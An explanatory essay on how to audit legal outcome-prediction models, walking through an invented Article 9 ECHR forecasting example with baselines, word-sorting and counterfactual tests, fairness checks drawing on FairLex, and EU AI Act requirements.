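Judges have to give reasons for important decisions, though a realist could reply that the published reasons may not be the real ones. Pasquale and Cashwell quote a Wisconsin government lawyer who defended a secret sentencing program by calling the judge's head "a black box, too". But the losing party can attack the published reasons on appeal, and a higher court can overturn a badly reasoned judgment without knowing what the judge was really thinking.

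The same applies to explanations written by a program. Bex and Prakken recommend that judges consider only the content of a legal explanation and ignore how well the program predicts, much as they would read an article in a law journal. Because the judge can test the argument independently, an explanation could then be useful even if it did not reflect how the program reached its answer, as with GPT-5.4's assessment of the prisoner's case. If a program were sorting thousands of applications, nobody would have time to check each explanation, so whatever the program actually relied on would determine who waits.

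## How to audit a legal prediction model

An audit should establish where a model's accuracy comes from before anyone acts on its forecasts. Santosh and colleagues recommend using source texts that do not reveal the outcome and testing simple predictors, such as text length and single words, to find misleading signals. They also recommend reporting how often each kind of complaint succeeds and recording outcomes in more detail. In their checklist, Medvedeva and McBride say developers should first state who will use the system and at what stage of a case, then check that the test data match the information that person would have. Developers should also decide what kind of explanation the use requires and identify possible harms to individuals and to the legal system.

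Neither list includes a pass mark, so an example may help show what counts as a pass. Suppose a legal charity wants to forecast whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation of Article 9, so it can advise applicants whether to settle. A developer offers it a neural model trained on 200 complaints and tested on 100 others, half of which succeeded. The model predicts 70 of the 100 outcomes correctly. These numbers and the results that follow from them are invented. The training sample is large for Article 9, since LexGLUE's training set has only 81 such complaints.

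### The use and the text

The charity would use the model after the court has sent a complaint to the government and published its summary of the applicant's account, so the model should be tested on these early summaries. If the developer tested it on the facts sections of finished judgments, the model fails this step, because the charity will never have those sections when it needs a forecast. The model might still forecast well from the early summaries, but nobody has measured how well.

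Medvedeva and McBride accept that finished judgments may help to train a model, as long as all testing uses documents from before the decision. They consider it most reliable to collect texts for pending cases and wait for the judgments.

A pass rules out wording influenced by the decision, but not reliance on the respondent state or the subject of the complaint.

### Labels and base rates

The auditor next compares a random sample of the labels with the court's rulings. Each applicant's complaint needs its own label, or Chaplin's facts would count as a violation because Eweida won. The auditor should also separate complaints that missed a deadline from those the court examined and rejected.

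If the auditor checks 50 labels and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be around 6%, because a dataset with that error rate would produce a sample of 50 with no mistakes about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor also checks that complaints from the same judgment are all in the training set or all in the test set, as Watson and colleagues ensured with their tribunal claims. Otherwise the model could score well by recognising facts from its training data.

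The base rates then show how much of the model's accuracy needs explaining. Always predicting a violation is right for 50 of the 100 test complaints. A second rule uses only the type of restriction. It predicts a violation when a state refused to register a religious organisation and no violation when a state banned religious dress, and it is right for 62. The model is right for eight more complaints than this rule, which ignores the state's reasons. If the model had gained none, the charity could use the rule instead. The gain suggests that the model has some further information, which may or may not be legally relevant.

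### A single-word baseline

The auditor trains a series of single-word decision trees on the same 200 summaries, as Santosh and colleagues did. The best tree is right for 66 of the test complaints, four fewer than the neural model. Checking for a few words would therefore nearly match the model's measured accuracy. The neural model may still work differently, since two models can reach similar scores by different methods.

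If the trees had done no better than guessing, the auditor could conclude that no small set of words predicts outcomes well in these data. The model could still be using revealing phrases, which a single-word tree cannot detect, so the test is worth repeating with sequences of two and three words.

### Sorting the words

Suppose the trees used 40 different words. Two experts in the court's case law sort them independently, following a written rule. Ichim's test left some points open, such as whether to judge a word separately for each article, so the rule should settle them in advance. For example:

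- Judge each word for Article 9 only, after reading it in ten randomly chosen sentences from the summaries.
- Accept a word if it names a condition that the court applies, or a fact that could help to meet or defeat one.
- Reject a word if it only indicates the subject, the state, the procedure or the format of the document, and record which.

Under this rule, "proportionate" passes, "november" fails, and "religious" fails because it only indicates what a case is about. The experts would have to sort the words again for religious discrimination complaints under Article 14, because "religious" might pass there.

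Suppose both experts accept 10 words, both reject 20, and they disagree about the other 10. They agree on 75% of the words. If one accepted 16 words in total and the other 14, they would agree on 53% by chance, so

κ = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.47

The auditor can put the ten disputed words in a separate group rather than make the experts compromise, then run the later tests with and without that group. If the conclusions are the same either way, the disagreement does not matter for this model.

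Even if the experts had accepted all 40 words, this would not prove that the model reasons legally. It could use an accepted word for the wrong reason, as with the quotations from Article 8 in the 2016 study, or rely on a feature that no word list would show, such as text length.

Finding "religious" on the list shows only that the word goes with one outcome more than the other in these data, which does not prove discrimination. The auditor still has to find out whether the model uses the word and whether believers of different faiths get different forecasts as a result.

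### Changing the suspect words

The auditor removes the 20 rejected words from the test summaries without retraining the model. Ten predictions change, seven from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, so the number of correct predictions falls from 70 to 66. The auditor should report the number of changed predictions as well as the score, because a fall of four cases makes the effect look smaller than it is.

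Deleting any words can change a neural model's predictions, so the auditor also removes 20 equally common words that no tree used, as a comparison. Three predictions change. The difference between ten and three suggests that the model relies on at least some of the rejected words. If both deletions had changed three predictions, the auditor would have had no evidence of this reliance, though the model could still be using synonyms. A new model trained without the rejected words is right for 69 complaints, almost as many as the original.

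Deleting the word "religious" is a poor way to test whether a model relies on it, because the deletion can change the facts of the case. If "the authorities dissolved a religious association" becomes "the authorities dissolved an association", the applicants may no longer have an Article 9 complaint. A better test keeps the word and changes the faith, for example from Baptist to Adventist in a case about a congregation that was refused registration. The court's margin of appreciation cannot depend on the content of a belief, so the forecast should stay the same. If forecasts consistently drop for one faith, that is evidence of unequal treatment.

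The auditor can replace one faith with another only in cases that don't depend on the practices of a particular faith. For example, changing a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion to a Baptist would remove the religious basis for the refusal.

### Similar complaints with different outcomes

The auditor collects 20 pairs of similar complaints from outside the training data, where only one complaint in each pair succeeded. For example, Eweida and Chaplin both wanted to wear a cross at work, and only Eweida won. Another pair might involve two congregations that were refused registration. The auditor then counts how often the model gives the higher score to the complaint that succeeded. A model that relied only on the word for the type of case, which both complaints share, would do no better than chance.

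Suppose the model ranks 13 of the 20 pairs correctly. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 13% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the model can tell the complaints apart. Ranking 15 correctly would be stronger evidence, since the chance of doing at least that well by tossing a coin is about 2%.

A poor result may also be due to the early summaries, which give only the applicant's side. The two experts should therefore rank the same pairs from the same summaries, provided they do not already know the outcomes. If they also get about 13 right, the summaries probably lack the necessary information. If they get 18 right, the model is missing something that a lawyer can find in the text.

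A perfect score would not prove that the model weighs reasons as the court does, because the word "health" alone could separate Chaplin from Eweida. A lawyer can test the model further by rewriting one summary so that, for example, the hospital objects to the cross to protect its public image instead of patient safety. The forecast should then move towards a violation.

### Reporting the results

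The auditor reports the model's score beside those of the simpler methods, and with and without the suspect words.

| Method | Correct forecasts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Predict a violation every time | 50 |
| Type of restriction only | 62 |
| Best single-word tree | 66 |
| Neural model | 70 |
| Neural model, rejected words removed from test texts | 66 |
| Neural model retrained without rejected words | 69 |
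| Neural model retrained without rejected or disputed words | 67 |

The standard error of the model's score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. The small differences between the original and retrained models could easily be due to chance, and so could part of the lead over the rule based on the type of restriction.

Based on these results, the charity could use the retrained model for rough planning across many complaints. But the charity should not use a forecast to advise an individual to settle, because the paired complaints gave little evidence that the model can distinguish a strong complaint from a weak one of the same kind.

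### How a fairness audit differs

A fairness audit compares a model's errors across groups of people, regardless of which words cause the errors. In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) define a fair classifier as one that performs about equally well for every group. They tested models on four legal datasets. One contains about 11,000 Strasbourg cases, for which they recorded the respondent state and, where possible, the applicant's gender and age, but not religion.

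A neural model that predicted which articles the court found violated had a macro-F1 of 70.2 in cases against Central and Eastern European states and 48.7 in cases against other states. It scored 54.4 for male applicants and 60.6 for female applicants. The paper's comparison of training methods implies a smaller gap between the groups of states, with scores of 61.5 and 44.9.

In that comparison, a word-level classifier scored 49.8 for one group of states and 43.8 for the other. Its gap was only 6 points, compared with 16.6 for the neural model, but it scored lower than the neural model for both groups. A smaller gap therefore does not mean that a model is more useful to anyone, or that it relies on better reasons. A model that relied on "november" could have equal error rates if the months were spread evenly across the groups.

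A model can score much worse on one group than another without relying on a protected characteristic, because it may have had fewer training cases from that group. In FairLex, four-fifths of the training cases were against Central and Eastern European states, so the model had fewer examples from other states. Group size cannot fully explain the unequal scores, however, because the smallest group had the worst score for only four of the ten characteristics that Chalkidis and colleagues examined across the four datasets.

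The charity's auditor should also check the direction of the errors. Suppose 60 of the 100 test complaints came from Christians and 40 from Muslims, and the model was right about 70% of each group. Of its 18 mistakes about Christians, 9 were failed complaints that it predicted would succeed and 9 were successful complaints that it predicted would fail. All 12 of its mistakes about Muslims were successful complaints that it predicted would fail. Although the model was equally accurate for both groups, a charity that followed its predictions would push Muslim applicants with good complaints towards settling.

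### Why deleting protected terms does not solve the problem

A developer might try to prevent unequal treatment by deleting every word that names a religion, but this can remove the facts a complaint depends on. If a national court gave custody to the father because the mother was a Jehovah's Witness, deleting "Jehovah's Witness" from the summary would remove the alleged reason for the decision and leave a description of an ordinary custody dispute.

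Deletion also leaves proxies, words that reveal the same information indirectly. "Headscarf", "mosque" and "imam" would still identify many Muslim applicants after the developer deleted "Muslim" and "Islam". To check for proxies, an auditor can train a second model to guess the deleted words from the remaining text. If the second model succeeds, the predictor could still treat Muslim applicants differently. But in a case about a headscarf ban, deleting "headscarf" would remove the act that the state restricted, which the court has to assess.

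In FairLex, Chalkidis and colleagues tested a less crude method, training models to hide the protected group just as Santosh and colleagues trained theirs to hide the rejected words. On the Strasbourg cases, this raised the score of the worse-served group of states from 44.9 to 47.9, but it lowered the score of the worst-served gender group from 54.4 to 51.5 and that of the worst-served age group from 46.2 to 40.6. None of the methods they tested reduced the gaps consistently.

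The charity would be safer leaving the religious terms in the text and testing how changing them affects the model's predictions. Deleting them would make it harder to notice that the model treats one faith differently.

### The cost of an audit

An audit mainly requires experts' time. Santosh and colleagues had their expert sort words partly because this takes much less effort than marking relevant passages or writing altered versions of cases, but they still describe their method as work-intensive. By comparison, reviewing the test claims in the tribunal study at the suggested pace would take each annotator about 28 hours.

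The auditor can save money by starting with the steps that require little legal expertise: checking the dates of the texts, calculating base rates and training a single-word baseline. If the test texts are finished judgments, there is no point in paying two lawyers to assemble pairs of complaints until the developer has tested the model properly. The pairs and the rewritten summaries are probably the most expensive steps, but they come closest to testing whether the model responds to legal reasons.

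### Models that take no word counts

If the charity used a large language model instead, single-word trees trained on the court's rulings would show which words in the summaries help predict the rulings, but not which ones the model relies on. To find those, the auditor can train the trees to predict the model's answers. If "november" helps predict them, the model may be relying on it, and the auditor can change the month in the prompt to see whether the answer changes. The auditor should run each prompt several times to allow for random variation.

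The test complaints also have to be newer than the model's training data. Watson and colleagues warn that this data may include public decisions and later commentary on them.

A language model can also explain its forecast, but a convincing explanation is no substitute for these tests. In the opinion piece *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, Medvedeva (2025) objected that researchers had rarely, if ever, checked whether generated legal reasoning was legally sound. Some had only measured how many words it shared with a reference text. The law students who rated GPT-5.4's assessments in 2026 went beyond counting shared words, but Medvedeva considers expert evaluation too costly and subjective for large-scale use. The auditor can still test the forecasts with paired complaints and altered facts, whatever the explanations.

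### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers and users of high-risk AI systems. These include systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), helping with either task is enough, and adding human review does not by itself exempt a system. A program that only sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance, can be exempt. It loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible on more than technical grounds, even if court staff check its recommendations.

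Under the draft guidelines, tools for parties and their lawyers fall outside this category, so the charity's model would not be high-risk on this ground. It probably would be high-risk if the developer sold it to a national court in the EU to help judges decide religious freedom claims. The classification depends on the intended use, even though the model could affect the same people and make the same mistakes in both cases.

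Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A court that uses such a system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. None of these duties specifically concerns legally irrelevant words, but the checks on labels, base rates and suspect words would help a developer show that it had met them.

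The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same start date for the list of high-risk uses that includes court tools. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes a grace period for some existing systems.

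The amendment also affects fairness audits. To compare errors across faiths, an auditor needs to know the applicants' religions, which EU law treats as sensitive data. Developers and users of AI systems, including systems that are not high-risk, may now process such data in exceptional cases if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as anonymised or synthetic data, would not be good enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They also must not give other parties access to it, which could make it difficult for the charity to hire an outside auditor for this part of the work.
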